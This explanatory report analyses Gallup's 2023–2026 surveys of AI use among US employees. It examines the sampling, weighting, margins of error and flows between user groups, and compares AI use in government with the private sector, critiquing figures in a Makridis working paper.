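# What Gallup's surveys show about AI use among US workers

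## What did Gallup report, and how does it measure AI use at work?

Gallup, an American polling and consulting company, has asked US employees since 2023 how often they use artificial intelligence (AI) in their jobs. On 11 March 2026 it published *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an article by Christos Makridis, one of its researchers. The article reported that the share of public-sector employees (those working for federal, state or local government) who used AI in their jobs a few times a year or more rose from 28% in the second quarter of 2024 to 43% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The private-sector figure for late 2025 was 41%. News outlets such as Smart Cities Dive took the 43% as a sign that government use of AI was rising.

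Gallup's broadest measure, which it calls total use, counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. That includes both a clerk who has asked a chatbot to tidy up three letters since January and a programmer who works with AI all day. The 43% covers only one group in a much larger survey, in which Gallup asks employees of every kind the same question. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the web page where it keeps the running results, puts total use among all employees at 53% in August 2026.

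### Who answers

The respondents come from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 adults that Gallup began recruiting in 2004. Only people Gallup invites can join. It picks telephone numbers and postal addresses at random, so every US household has a known chance of selection. Many online panels let people sign themselves up, and Gallup points out that any given person's chance of being in such a panel is unknown. This matters more than usual for a survey about AI, because people who seek out online surveys may well be more comfortable with new software than their colleagues are.

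Random invitation does not guarantee a representative panel, because most people decline. Gallup (2022) gave a typical recruitment rate of about 10%, and a typical response rate of about 40% for a 15-minute survey left open for a week. At those rates, about four of every hundred people Gallup first selects answer a given survey, and fewer after accounting for members who leave. People under 30, people with a high school education or less, Black and Hispanic members, and Spanish speakers leave most often. To keep members, Gallup pays them about $5 a survey on average, and pays more to groups that tend not to answer. Low response makes a result wrong only if the people who answer use AI more, or less, than otherwise similar people who don't, which is hard to check from the survey itself.

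Gallup's workforce survey samples panel members aged 18 and over who work full or part time for an organization. They fill in a web questionnaire without an interviewer. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports 23,068 respondents for August 2025, and Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports 23,717 for February 2026.

The web survey can reach only the roughly 80,000 of the panel's 100,000 members who can receive surveys by email. In other studies, Gallup can reach the rest by post or telephone. Gallup wrote in its 2022 notes on the panel that leaving out people without internet access matters most when the topic is related to internet use, as AI use is. Most people with jobs are online, so the effect is probably small, but it would raise the estimate.

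Gallup then weights the answers, so that some people's count for more than others'. Each panel member starts with a base weight that reflects their chance of selection. Gallup adjusts these weights until the sample matches the US adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using targets from the Current Population Survey, the federal government's monthly household survey. For example, if graduates made up 60% of respondents but 40% of the population, each graduate's answer would count as 0.67 of an answer (40 divided by 60) and each non-graduate's as 1.5 (60 divided by 40). The usual procedure, called raking, corrects for one characteristic at a time and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them.

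If graduates use AI more than other workers do, a sample with too many graduates would overstate use, and the weighting corrects this. But the weighting has no targets for occupation, industry or type of employer, so the weighted sample could still have too many or too few software developers, or the wrong mix of office staff and road crews among government workers.

### What Gallup asks

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper based on the same survey, gives the wording of the question. Gallup first tells respondents that AI means a computer "does or enhances a task" that people normally do. It then asks, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", and offers seven answers.

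The definition names no product and covers more than generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. Each respondent has to decide whether a spam filter or a scheduling program counts. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that a similarly abstract definition, tested for a different Gallup survey, confused people more than it helped them.

Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 12% of US workers used AI at work daily in the fourth quarter of 2025, 26% used it frequently and 49% said they never used it. Total use was 46%, and the shares for the other groups can be found by subtraction.

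| Answer | Group | Share of all employees, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Frequent use | 12% |
| A few times a week | Frequent use | 14% |
| A few times a month, or a few times a year | Occasional use | 20% |
| Once a year, or less often than once a year | Outside total use | about 5% |
| Never | Outside total use | 49% |

Total use combines frequent and occasional use. The shares for total use and "never", 46% and 49%, add up to 95%, because about one employee in twenty uses AI once a year or less. (Gallup rounds its percentages, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 6%.) Gallup counts these people neither as users nor as "never". In his paper, Makridis groups them with employees who answered "never" and labels the whole group "never", so the label covers more people there than in Gallup's articles. The boundary also affects how to read a rise in total use, since an employee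 who tried AI once last year and four times this year enters total use without being new to the technology.

At the other end of the scale, "daily" covers both people who ask one question each morning and people who use AI throughout the day. Lau and Nugroho found in test interviews that these two groups differed strongly, and Gallup split the category for its worldwide poll, but the workplace question has only one daily answer. That question also measures only how often people use AI, not hours, tasks or results, and doesn't distinguish between employer-provided software and a chatbot on the employee's own phone.

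Small changes in wording can shift such figures considerably. Gallup also asks whether the respondent's organization has integrated AI, and until the middle of 2025 it offered only "yes" and "no" as answers. In May 2025, 44% said yes. In August 2025, Gallup added "don't know", which 23% chose, and the yes share fell to 37%. It is very unlikely that a net 7% of employees had employers who gave up AI that summer; many respondents had been guessing before. Gallup warns readers not to compare results for this question from before and after the change, but the warning does not cover the question about AI use.

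### How large the sampling error is

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The customary measure of this is the 95% margin of error: if Gallup repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 results in 100 would lie within the margin of the true figure. For a percentage the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √( d × p(1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of respondents, p is the share who gave the answer (0.46 for 46%), and d is the design effect, a correction for weighting and other departures from simple random sampling. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side that takes in 95% of results. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25, so that the published margin is safe for every question in the survey.

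Andy Kemp (2026), in *Which Roles Use AI More Frequently in U.S. Workplaces*, lists the ingredients for each round:

| Round | Dates | Employees surveyed | Margin (points) | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 11–25 May 2023 | 18,871 | ±1.1 | 2.25 |
| Q2 2024 | 11–25 May 2024 | 21,543 | ±1.0 | 2.25 |
| Q2 2025 | 7–16 May 2025 | 19,043 | ±1.1 | 2.29 |
| Q3 2025 | 5–19 August 2025 | 23,068 | ±1.0 | 2.46 |
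| Q4 2025 | 30 October–13 November 2025 | 22,368 | ±1.0 | 2.26 |

For the fourth quarter of 2025, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(2.26 × 0.25 / 22,368) = 0.0099, or 1.0 percentage point. Without the design effect of 2.26, it would be 0.66 of a point. The 22,368 weighted answers give about as much precision as 9,900 answers from a simple random sample (22,368 divided by 2.26).

Weighting reduces precision because the result depends more on fewer people. If one respondent counts three times as much as another, so does the random error from having drawn that person. A common approximation for the design effect is n × Σw² / (Σw)², where w is each person's weight. In the example of the graduates, 60 people in a hundred have a weight of 0.67 and 40 have a weight of 1.5. The formula gives 1.17, so the hundred answers are about as precise as 86 unweighted ones. Gallup corrects for six characteristics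 at once as well as for unequal chances of selection, so its weights vary more and it loses more precision. Weighting still usually improves the estimate overall, because it adds a little noise and, if the weights work as intended, removes a good deal of bias.

The published margin of one point applies to all employees together, and the margin for any subgroup is wider because it has fewer respondents. A group of 3,000 respondents with the same design effect would have a margin of about 2.7 points, so a gap of one or two points between groups of that size is weak evidence of a real difference. Total use went from 45% in the third quarter of 2025 to 46% in the fourth. If the two samples were independent, the margin on that change would be about 1.4 points (the square root of 1.0² + 1.0²), so Kemp was right to describe use as flat. Many of the same people answer in successive rounds, which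 probably makes the true margin on a change somewhat smaller.

These calculations don't account for people who refused to join the panel, members without email, or respondents who interpreted the definition differently. In a survey this large, these are likely the bigger sources of error, and there is no formula for calculating them.

### How many people answered the AI question

Gallup asked about AI once a year, in the second quarter, until it switched to asking every quarter in the second quarter of 2025. It has no data between May 2024 and May 2025, so its surveys can't show when during that year AI use rose.

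The number of answers is less clear than it looks. Makridis writes in his paper that roughly 10,000 people respond to the AI questions in each quarter, which is under half of the full sample. His own summary table supports this only for the early rounds. It has 9,322 observations for 2023 and 9,966 for 2024, but 52,729 for the three rounds of 2025 and 22,563 for the first quarter of 2026 alone. The 10,000 seems to be a description of 2023 and 2024 that he carried over to later rounds. (The paper has another slip of this sort: Makridis gives a sample of 19,043 for the second quarter of 2024, a number that belongs to the second quarter of 2025 in Gallup's own table.)

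Only about half the sample appears in the first two years, most likely because Gallup put the AI question to only some respondents while the subject was new. Makridis does not explain the gap, but he says Gallup put other workplace questions in the survey to subsets of respondents by design, which keeps questionnaires short. His analysis covers only people aged 20 to 65, but that limit cannot account for the missing half, since it removes only about 5% of the sample in early 2026. If Gallup did ask only a subset about AI, the margin of error on the 2023 and 2024 figures for AI use is about 1.5 points, not the 1.0 or 1.1 that Gallup published for the full samples. The difference hardly matters for the workforce as a whole, where the figure rose from 28% to 43%, but it matters more for small groups in those years.

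Differences in who is included probably also explain a mismatch in the published results. In the fourth quarter of 2025, total use was 46% among all employees, but 43% in the public sector and 41% in the private sector. The overall figure can't be higher than the figure for every group in it. Nonprofit employees, whom Makridis treats separately in his paper, would have to use AI far more than everyone else to close the gap, and his paper doesn't show that they do. The sector figures are therefore safer to compare with each other than with the national 46%.

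### Gallup's interest in the subject

Gallup also sells workplace consulting, including advice on AI adoption, and offers organizations the use of the panel for market research. Makridis works for Gallup, and his paper uses Gallup's data with the company's permission.

This interest is least likely to have affected Gallup's count of AI users. Gallup publishes its sample sizes and design effects, and a firm trying to promote AI would be unlikely to report that 49% of employees never use it. Gallup's advice is more exposed to the interest, because the company sells leadership development. It names manager support as the strongest driver of AI adoption and urges employers to begin by equipping their managers. The advice may still be sound, but it needs stronger evidence than the percentages do.

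## How fast has AI use at work grown since 2023?

Total use among US employees rose from 21% in May 2023 to 53% in August 2026, the latest round Gallup has published. Over the same period, frequent use rose from 11% to 32% and daily use from 4% to 16%. The first round came about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the series covers most of the time workers have had such chatbots. The starting figures are above zero partly because Gallup's definition of AI includes older software.

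| Round | Total use | Frequent use | Daily use | Occasional use (total minus frequent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% | 10% |
| Q2 2024 | 28% (ages 20–65) | 12% (ages 20–65) | 4% | 16% (ages 20–65) |
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 22% |
| Q4 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 20% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 22% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 21% |

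Most of the early figures come from Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* (2025), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). The daily figure for 2023 comes from a news report, Tech.co's *Poll*. The table's 2024 figures come from the working paper by Makridis. His totals are one or two points below Gallup's in the other survey rounds where both are available, so Gallup's total for 2024 was probably 29% or 30%.

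### Growth in points and in ratios

Total use gained the most percentage points and daily use multiplied the most:

| Measure | Q2 2023 to August 2026 | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total use | 21% to 53% | 32 | 2.5 |
| Frequent use | 11% to 32% | 21 | 2.9 |
| Daily use | 4% to 16% | 12 | 4.0 |

Daily use rose from 4% to 16%, which a headline could truthfully report as a quadrupling or as a 12-point rise. The quadrupling sounds more dramatic because ratios look large when the starting figure is small. Ratios are also less precise. Gallup rounds to whole percentages, so the 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, and the 16% anything from 15.5% to 16.5%. Daily use therefore grew by a factor of between about 3.4 and 4.7, before accounting for sampling error.

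Growth ratios also have to fall as use approaches 100%. Total use almost doubled in the two years to mid-2025, but it can't double again from 53%. A fairer test of whether growth is slowing is how fast the share of employees not counted in total use is shrinking. That share fell from 79% in May 2023 to 60% in May 2025 and 47% in August 2026, a decline of about 13% a year in the first period and about 18% a year in the second. By this test, the spread of AI to new users had not slowed by the summer of 2026.

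Total use grew at a nearly steady rate, rising by about 9 percentage points in the year to mid-2024, 11 in the year to mid-2025 (both from Makridis's figures) and 12 in the year to mid-2026 (from Gallup's). Frequent use grew faster each year, with gains of about 2, 7 and 11 points over the same periods.

Most of the growth between 2023 and 2024 came from people who used AI only occasionally. Makridis reports that occasional use rose from 9.7% to 16.0%, while frequent use rose from 9.7% to 12.1% and daily use did not visibly change. In the following year, both occasional and frequent use grew. Since mid-2025, occasional use has stayed between 20% and 22%. Total use and frequent use each rose 13 points between May 2025 and August 2026, so frequent use accounted for the whole net increase.

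### When total use paused

Frequent use and total use diverged most clearly in the fourth quarter of 2025, when frequent use rose from 23% to 26% and total use stayed flat. Becker's Hospital Review's *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* (2026) reported that all measures were up, but the one-point rise in total use was within the margin of error. Kemp found that in technology companies, where use was already very high, total use rose by one point that quarter and frequent use by seven.

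Kemp then suggested that overall adoption appeared to be slowing, but in February 2026 Kemp reported a four-point jump, to 50%. Total use rose another two points by May and one more by August. One flat quarter was too little evidence of a slowdown, and two quarters of modest growth are not much better, though growth may have slowed during 2026.

Frequent use has risen in every round since Gallup began asking quarterly, but the gains have shrunk from four points to three, and then to two in each of the last three rounds. Some of this slowdown could be sampling error, since a one-point difference between quarterly gains is too small to measure.

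### Who produces the growth

A steady share of occasional users could mean that nobody new is starting and the same people are using AI more, or that new people keep starting while earlier starters move on to frequent use. Percentages from separate rounds can't show which is happening, but Gallup's survey data can, because many panel members answer more than once.

Makridis followed 33,743 workers, 63% of whom answered in at least two survey rounds, and compared each person's answers from one round to the next. This gave him 46,067 comparisons between May 2023 and early 2026. He sorted people into frequent users, occasional users, and non-users (those who use AI at most once a year).

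| Group in one round | Non-user in the next | Occasional user in the next | Frequent user in the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-user | 75.4% | 16.2% | 8.4% |
| Occasional user | 17.5% | 54.6% | 27.9% |
| Frequent user | 7.1% | 15.5% | 77.3% |

Each row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding. Of 100 occasional users, for example, about 28 had become frequent users by the next round and 17 or 18 had stopped using AI. Frequent users were the most likely to stay in their group, but more than a fifth had moved to a lower-use group. Among workers who answered at least twice, 43% changed group at some point.

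Makridis concludes that growth since 2024 has come from "occasional users converting to frequent use rather than new adopters". Occasional users were more than three times as likely as non-users to become frequent users by the next survey round. But there were far more non-users, so just as many new frequent users could have come from that group.

His other figures make it possible to work out the numbers. He reports that 13.5% of all comparisons show a non-user starting. Since 24.6% of non-users started (16.2% plus 8.4%), non-users must have been about 55% of the people compared (13.5 divided by 24.6). The same reasoning, applied to the 5.5% of comparisons that show someone stopping, gives about 22% occasional users and 23% frequent users. For every 1,000 workers, the flows between one round and the next were then roughly these:

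| Movement | Up | Down | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between occasional and frequent use | 62 | 36 | 26 |
| Between non-use and frequent use | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| Between non-use and occasional use | 89 | 39 | 50 |

Of the 108 new frequent users, 62 had been occasional users and the rest had not used AI. Other people moved the opposite way, from frequent use to occasional use or none. The net gain in frequent users was 30 from non-users and 26 from occasional users. Across the whole sample, 135 people started using AI and 55 stopped. New adopters were therefore a large part of the growth, at least over the period as a whole.

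Makridis's claim is about the later part of that period. About one in five occasional users moved up to frequent use in 2024, one in three in mid-2025 and one in four in early 2026. He writes that the share of non-users who started using AI was comparatively stable, which he takes as a sign that the supply of new adopters had largely levelled off by mid-2025.

These rates don't show that new adoption levelled off, because the gap between survey rounds shrank from a year to three months after May 2025. If about the same share of non-users started in three months as had previously started in twelve, people were starting faster than before. Similarly, one in four occasional users moving up within three months is a faster pace than one in three within a year. Mistakes in survey answers occur however short the gap is, so they would account for some of this apparent speed. Even so, Makridis's own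 total rose nine points between mid-2025 and early 2026, which is hard to explain if new adoption had levelled off.

He also attributes the continued growth of frequent use to a growing group of occasional users, but a better explanation is that new AI users kept replacing the occasional users who left. In his figures the group barely grew, going from 20.2% of workers in mid-2025 to 18.8% at the end of the year and 21.3% in early 2026. In the pooled flows, about 100 people per 1,000 left occasional use between rounds, 62 of them for frequent use, and most of their replacements had been non-users.

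### What would happen if the rates never changed

The transition table also gives a rough idea of where such movements lead. Suppose that all workers moved between the groups at exactly these rates, round after round. The shares would change by less and less, and would eventually settle where as many people enter each group as leave it. Write N, O and F for the shares of non-users, occasional users and frequent users. The first two conditions below balance the flows out of and into N and O:

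0.246 N = 0.175 O + 0.071 F

0.454 O = 0.162 N + 0.155 F

N + O + F = 1

At these rates, the shares would settle at about 31% non-users, 26% occasional users and 43% frequent users, whatever the starting point. Total use would level off at 69%, with individuals still moving in and out. The non-user share would hold steady because equal numbers of workers would start and stop using AI between rounds. Out of every 100 workers, 7.6 would start, which is 24.6% of the 31 non-users. Another 7.6 would stop, made up of 17.5% of the 26 occasional users and 7.1% of the 43 frequent users.

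This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the rates overestimate past growth. Applying the table to Gallup's May 2025 shares (60% non-users, 21% occasional users, 19% frequent users) five times, once for each quarterly round up to August 2026, gives 65% total use and 39% frequent use. Gallup found 53% and 32%.

One reason for the miss is that Makridis pooled all the survey rounds. The table mixes changes over a year with changes over three months, so one step in it is longer than a quarter but has no fixed length. Pooling also averages the slow growth of 2023 with the faster growth of 2025.

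Answering errors can also look like changes in AI use. Someone who uses AI about twice a year could easily choose "once a year" in May and "a few times a year" in August. If 1,000 non-users never changed their habits, but 5% of them at random gave an answer that counted them as users in each round, about 48 would seem to start between the two rounds and another 48 would seem to stop. These errors wouldn't change the total number of apparent users between rounds, but they would inflate the numbers who seem to start and stop.

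Other answers in the same data also show signs of such noise. Gallup asks people how long they have worked for their employer, and some report a shorter time than they did in the previous round. A new job would explain a large drop, but Makridis treats drops of less than a year, about 40% of all drops, as rounding or other noise. If people are inconsistent about their years in a job, they are probably at least as inconsistent about how often they use AI.

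The example also assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of moving, but a non-user with a desk job is probably more likely to start using AI than one who lays bricks. As the likelier ones start, the remaining non-users will tend to have less reason to, so the rate of starting should fall, though new software could push it back up. The 69% is therefore neither a ceiling nor an expected level, but the table makes it plausible that a sizeable minority of workers could remain non-users for a long time even while many people start each year.

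### How many employers have adopted AI

Gallup separately asks employees whether their employer has integrated AI. In August 2026, 49% said yes, up from 37% a year earlier.

| Round | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 33% | 67% | not offered |
| May 2025 | 44% | 56% | not offered |
| Q3 2025 | 37% | 40% | 23% |
| Q4 2025 | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 41% | about 39% | about 20% |
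| Q2 2026 | 47% | about 33% | about 20% |
| August 2026 | 49% | – | – |

Comparable figures show that adoption rose by twelve points from August 2025 to August 2026. The first two rows predate the "don't know" option, so the 44% from May 2025 is not directly comparable with the 49% from August 2026. Comparing them would suggest a rise of only five points in fifteen months.

The break gives a rough way to join the two series. When Kemp reported the first results with the new "don't know" option, "yes" had fallen by 7 points and "no" by 16. If employers' actual use of AI didn't change that summer, about 30% of the people who didn't know had previously guessed "yes" (7 divided by 23). Counting 30% of the "don't know" answers as "yes" in the second quarter of 2026 would raise that quarter's 47% to about 53%. Under the old question, the series would then run 33%, 44% and 53% in three successive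 springs, which suggests fairly steady growth. This is only an approximation, because some employers surely did adopt AI during the summer of 2025, which would make the true share of "yes" guessers higher than 30%.

Half of the rise in the new series came in one quarter, when the share answering "yes" went from 41% to 47% between February and May 2026. Kemp argues that employers adopted more AI that spring, and that the rise didn't come only from employees learning about tools already in place. Otherwise the share answering "don't know" should have fallen, but it stayed at one in five. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Some employees may have learned of existing tools while others became unsure, leaving the "don't know" share unchanged, and some who had wrongly answered "no" may have switched to "yes".

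The 49% is a share of employees, although Gallup's web page at one point calls it a share of organizations. An employer with 50,000 staff therefore counts for far more in this series than one with five. If large employers adopt AI sooner than small ones, the share of organizations that have adopted it will be lower than 49%.

Over the year to August 2026, employer adoption of AI grew by 12 points and total use by 8, so the gap between them narrowed. In the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees used AI at work, but only 37% said their organization had adopted it. At least 8% of employees must therefore have used AI without reporting that their employer had adopted it. Kemp suggests that some used personal tools and that others did not know what their organization was doing. By August 2026, the minimum had fallen to 4%. The actual share is larger in both years because some people in organizations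 that have adopted AI don't use it.

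## How does government compare with the private sector?

In late 2025, government employees were about as likely as private-sector employees to use AI at work, but they used it less often. Makridis reported that 43% of public-sector employees and 41% of private-sector employees used AI in the fourth quarter. In the public sector, 21% used it frequently (at least a few times a week) and 22% occasionally, compared with 25% and 16% in the private sector. Frequent users therefore made up about 49% of AI users in government and 61% in the private sector.

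Total use in the public sector was 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% a year later. Smart Cities Dive reports frequent use in government at 10% in 2023, which leaves 7% for occasional use. By late 2025, occasional use in government had risen by 15 points and frequent use by 11. In the workforce as a whole, frequent use rose more than occasional use, by 15 points compared with 10.

Makridis's article gives private-sector figures only for late 2025. WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*, a news report on the same findings, adds totals of 26% for "early 2024" and 37% for "early 2025". Gallup's only AI surveys in the first half of those years took place in May, so these totals must come from the second-quarter rounds.

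| Round | Public-sector total use | Private-sector total use |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 17% | – |
| Q2 2024 | 28% | 26% |
| Q2 2025 | – | 37% |
| Q4 2025 | 43% | 41% |

In May 2024, total AI use was already two points higher in government than in the private sector, and it rose 15 points in both over the next eighteen months. Government therefore had no gap in total use to close, although Makridis credits federal and state workers with "closing what many had assumed was a wide technology gap".

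The assumption of a wide gap came partly from comparing different surveys. In October 2024, Giesecke (2024), a research fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, presented a survey of more than 1,000 people in 12 states who worked for state and local governments, school districts, other local bodies and higher education. The Hoover Institution reported that one in four used generative AI for work and one in six used it at least weekly, and concluded that government trailed the private sector. For the private sector, Giesecke cited surveys by McKinsey and by Microsoft and LinkedIn, in which about two in three respondents reported using generative AI at work.

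The one-in-four figure for government is close to the 28% Gallup found that spring, but the two-in-three figure for the private sector is far above Gallup's 26%. The private-sector figure came from a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of knowledge workers, who use AI much more than private-sector employees in general, so it was a poor benchmark for a survey of government staff of all kinds. Gallup's comparison is much better because it asked both groups the same question in one survey.

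### Could the gaps be chance?

Gallup has not published the number of respondents in each sector, so the figures here are estimates. Government employs about 15% of US workers, private companies about 75% and nonprofits about 10%. If Gallup's whole fourth-quarter sample of 22,368 matched those proportions, it included about 3,400 public-sector and 16,800 private-sector employees. If only about 10,000 people answered the AI question, as Makridis's working paper suggests for each quarter, the numbers were about 1,500 and 7,500. The larger numbers are more likely for late 2025.

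The margin of error on a gap between two groups combines the sampling error of both:

margin = 1.96 × √( d × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

Here p₁ and n₁ are the percentage and number of respondents for one sector, p₂ and n₂ are those for the other, and d is the design effect, which was 2.26 that quarter.

| Gap between the sectors, Q4 2025 | Size (points) | Margin with 3,400 and 16,800 respondents | Margin with 1,500 and 7,500 respondents |
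|---|---|---|---|
| Total use (government higher) | 2 | ±2.7 | ±4.1 |
| Frequent use (private sector higher) | 4 | ±2.3 | ±3.4 |
| Occasional use (government higher) | 6 | ±2.3 | ±3.4 |

The two-point lead in total use is within the margin of error in both cases, so it could easily be chance. Without the design effect from weighting, the margins would be 1.8 and 2.7 points, and the lead would just exceed the margin in the larger sample. Rounding adds more doubt, since the unrounded gap between 43% and 41% could be anywhere from one to three points.

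Government also led by two points in 2024, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation. But even if the two rounds were independent, the margin of error on the average lead would be about 2.3 points, which is larger than the lead itself. Many of the same panel members answered both times, so the true margin is probably wider. The news outlet Semafor called the two sectors' rates similar, which fits the evidence better than Makridis's "slightly ahead".

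The private sector's lead in frequent AI use and government's lead in occasional use are both larger than their margins of error, so they are probably real. The growth in government workers' AI use from 28% to 43% is probably real too. Even with only 1,500 public-sector respondents in each round, the margin of error on that change would be about 5 points, a third of the rise.

### The mix of jobs

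Even a real difference between the sectors could come from the jobs people do rather than who employs them. Makridis notes that white-collar work makes up a smaller share of jobs in the private sector, which includes most of the country's shops, restaurants, factories and building sites. AI is more useful for desk work than for manual work such as construction. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Kemp found that total AI use was 66% in remote-capable jobs (those that people could reasonably do from home) and 32% in other jobs.

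Suppose those two rates applied in government and the private sector alike, and let s be the share of a sector's jobs that are remote-capable. Total use in the sector would then be

66% × s + 32% × (1 − s) = 32% + 34% × s

If remote-capable workers used AI at the same rate in both sectors, and so did other workers, government's 43% usage would imply that about 32% of its jobs are remote-capable, and the private sector's 41% would imply about 26%. That difference of six jobs in every hundred would account for government's entire lead.

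The difference in remote-capable jobs does not explain the private sector's lead in frequent use. Kemp reports frequent use at 40% in remote-capable jobs and 17% in others. Government has six more remote-capable jobs in every hundred than the private sector, so it should be about 1.4 points ahead. It was four points behind, so the private sector's lead among people in similar jobs would be more than five points. An older split by job type gives a similar result. In 2025 Gallup found frequent use of 27% among white-collar employees and 9% among production and front-line workers, so government would be expected to be about one point ahead.

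A six-point difference in the share of remote-capable jobs would explain government's two-point lead in total AI use, but the actual difference could be larger. If it were 15 points, government should lead by about five points. A lead of only two points would then mean that government employees were less likely to use AI than private-sector employees in similar jobs.

Teachers complicate this calculation. Most work in classrooms, yet Kemp puts total use in primary and secondary education at 56%, compared with 32% for jobs that people can't do from home. State and local governments employ most US teachers, and about half of all state and local employees work in education. Government could therefore reach 43% with fewer remote-capable jobs than the formula implies. A better test would compare public and private employees within the same occupation. The survey data should allow this for large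 occupations, but Makridis has not published such a comparison.

Frequent AI use is almost as low in government (21%) as in retail (19%). Makridis nevertheless places government workers in the middle of the range of industries, citing the retail figure and finance's 40%. That description fits total use better. Kemp puts total use in the "government or public policy" industry at roughly 41% to 43%, alongside healthcare, manufacturing and community services, and well above retail's 33%. That industry is narrower than the public sector, since a public-school teacher works for a local government but belongs to the education industry.

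### Federal, state and local, and nonprofit workers

In his working paper, Makridis separates federal employees from state and local ones, and nonprofits from private companies. He shows the results in a chart and describes most of them in round numbers, so the figures for frequent use below are approximate.

| Round | Federal | State and local | Private | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | between 7% and 11% | 11% | 7% |
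| Mid-2025 | mid-teens | mid-teens | 21% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | mid-20s | mid-20s | 29% | just below private |

In 2023, federal and private-sector employees were level in AI use. By mid-2025, federal employees had fallen about six points behind, and by early 2026 the gap was about four points. Makridis writes that federal workers closed "much of the gap", but it narrowed by only about two points.

The federal sample is also small. About one government employee in eight works for the federal government, so a survey of 22,563 people would include roughly 420 federal employees. The margin of error would be about 6 points for their rate of frequent AI use and about 8 points for the change since mid-2025. The rise from the mid-teens to the mid-20s is a little larger than that, so federal use probably grew, but the sample is far too small to detect a two-point narrowing of the gap.

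Gallup ran its fourth-quarter survey from 30 October to 13 November 2025, almost entirely during a federal shutdown, when many federal employees were on unpaid leave. The shutdown may have changed which federal employees answered, or how they described their work, so that quarter's results are a poor guide to AI use among federal employees. The shutdown would have had little effect on the public-sector total, because most government employees work for states, counties, cities and school districts.

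Occasional AI use is especially common among state and local employees. It was already in the high teens in percentage terms in 2024, and Makridis puts it in the mid-to-high 20s after that, the highest of the four groups. He interprets this as a sign that many of these employees have tried AI but not made it routine. Teachers may account for part of it, since occasional use was also high in education in early 2026.

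Nonprofit workers are a useful comparison because many of them, like many government workers, work in schools, hospitals and social services. Their rate of frequent AI use was the lowest of the four groups in 2023 but had caught up with the private sector's by mid-2025, while government lagged behind both. This suggests that something about government itself, rather than public-service work in general, kept frequent use down. Makridis suggests stricter compliance rules and weaker organizational support as reasons. But nonprofits may just have more desk jobs than governments do, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations without figures on job mix.

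AI use also varies widely between federal agencies, which a single percentage doesn't show. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, examined agencies' published lists of AI projects, among other records, and found that federal use remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. The lists cover what agencies run officially, while Gallup counts what employees do, including with tools their agency may not know about. In a survey by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, only about a third of respondents said their work unit was fully or somewhat prepared to use AI tools, the news site MeriTalk reports. That is compatible with about a quarter of federal employees using AI frequently, though being prepared to use AI is different from using it.

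For years the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, ran the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey across the government. A question on AI use in that survey would have reached far more than 420 people and could have been used to check Gallup's federal figures. In July 2026 the agency's director told agencies to run their own surveys from then on (Kupor, 2026, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*). Outsiders who want a government-wide figure will have to combine the agencies' results, if the agencies ask about AI at all.

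The comparison between sectors also ends in February 2026, because Gallup has not reported separate figures for government and the private sector in its later results.

### Why both sectors fall below the national figure

Both sector figures lie below the 46% that Kemp gives for all employees in the same quarter. If Makridis left nonprofit workers out of both, they would have to use AI far more than everyone else to make up the difference. Using the same employment shares as before, and writing N for total use in nonprofits,

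0.75 × 41% + 0.15 × 43% + 0.10 × N = 46%

which gives N = 88%. That is higher than the 77% Kemp found in the technology industry, and Makridis's paper rules it out. Frequent use in nonprofits was no higher than in private companies, and occasional use was below the mid-to-high 20s of state and local government. Together these put total use in nonprofits at no more than about 55%, which would bring the overall figure to only 42.7%.

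The difference is probably due in part to Makridis using a different sample. Among the 20-to-65-year-olds in his paper, 25.0% used AI frequently and 18.8% used it occasionally that quarter, or 43.8% in total. If his article uses the same sample, only about one percentage point remains unexplained, and rounding could account for almost half of that.

The age limit doesn't explain why Makridis's total (43.8%) is lower than Gallup's (46%). It removes about 5% of respondents, all under 20 or over 65, and about 88% of them would have to use AI to account for the difference. Makridis finds that frequent use declines with age, so leaving out the older respondents should, if anything, raise his total.

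Earlier rounds have the same problem. Private-sector use was 37% in May 2025, when Gallup's national figure was 40%. Private companies employ about three quarters of all workers, so their figure should be close to the national one unless everyone else uses AI far more. Because the mismatch recurs, it more likely comes from how Makridis built the sector figures than from a one-time error. A consistent difference would have little effect on the trend within each sector.

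Two other comparisons suggest that 43% is too low for government. Total use was at least 56% in education and 42% in the government industry. If nearly half of public-sector employees work in education and the rest used AI at about the government industry's rate, the public-sector total would be around 48%. Public schools and colleges may use AI less than private ones, but most schools are public, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

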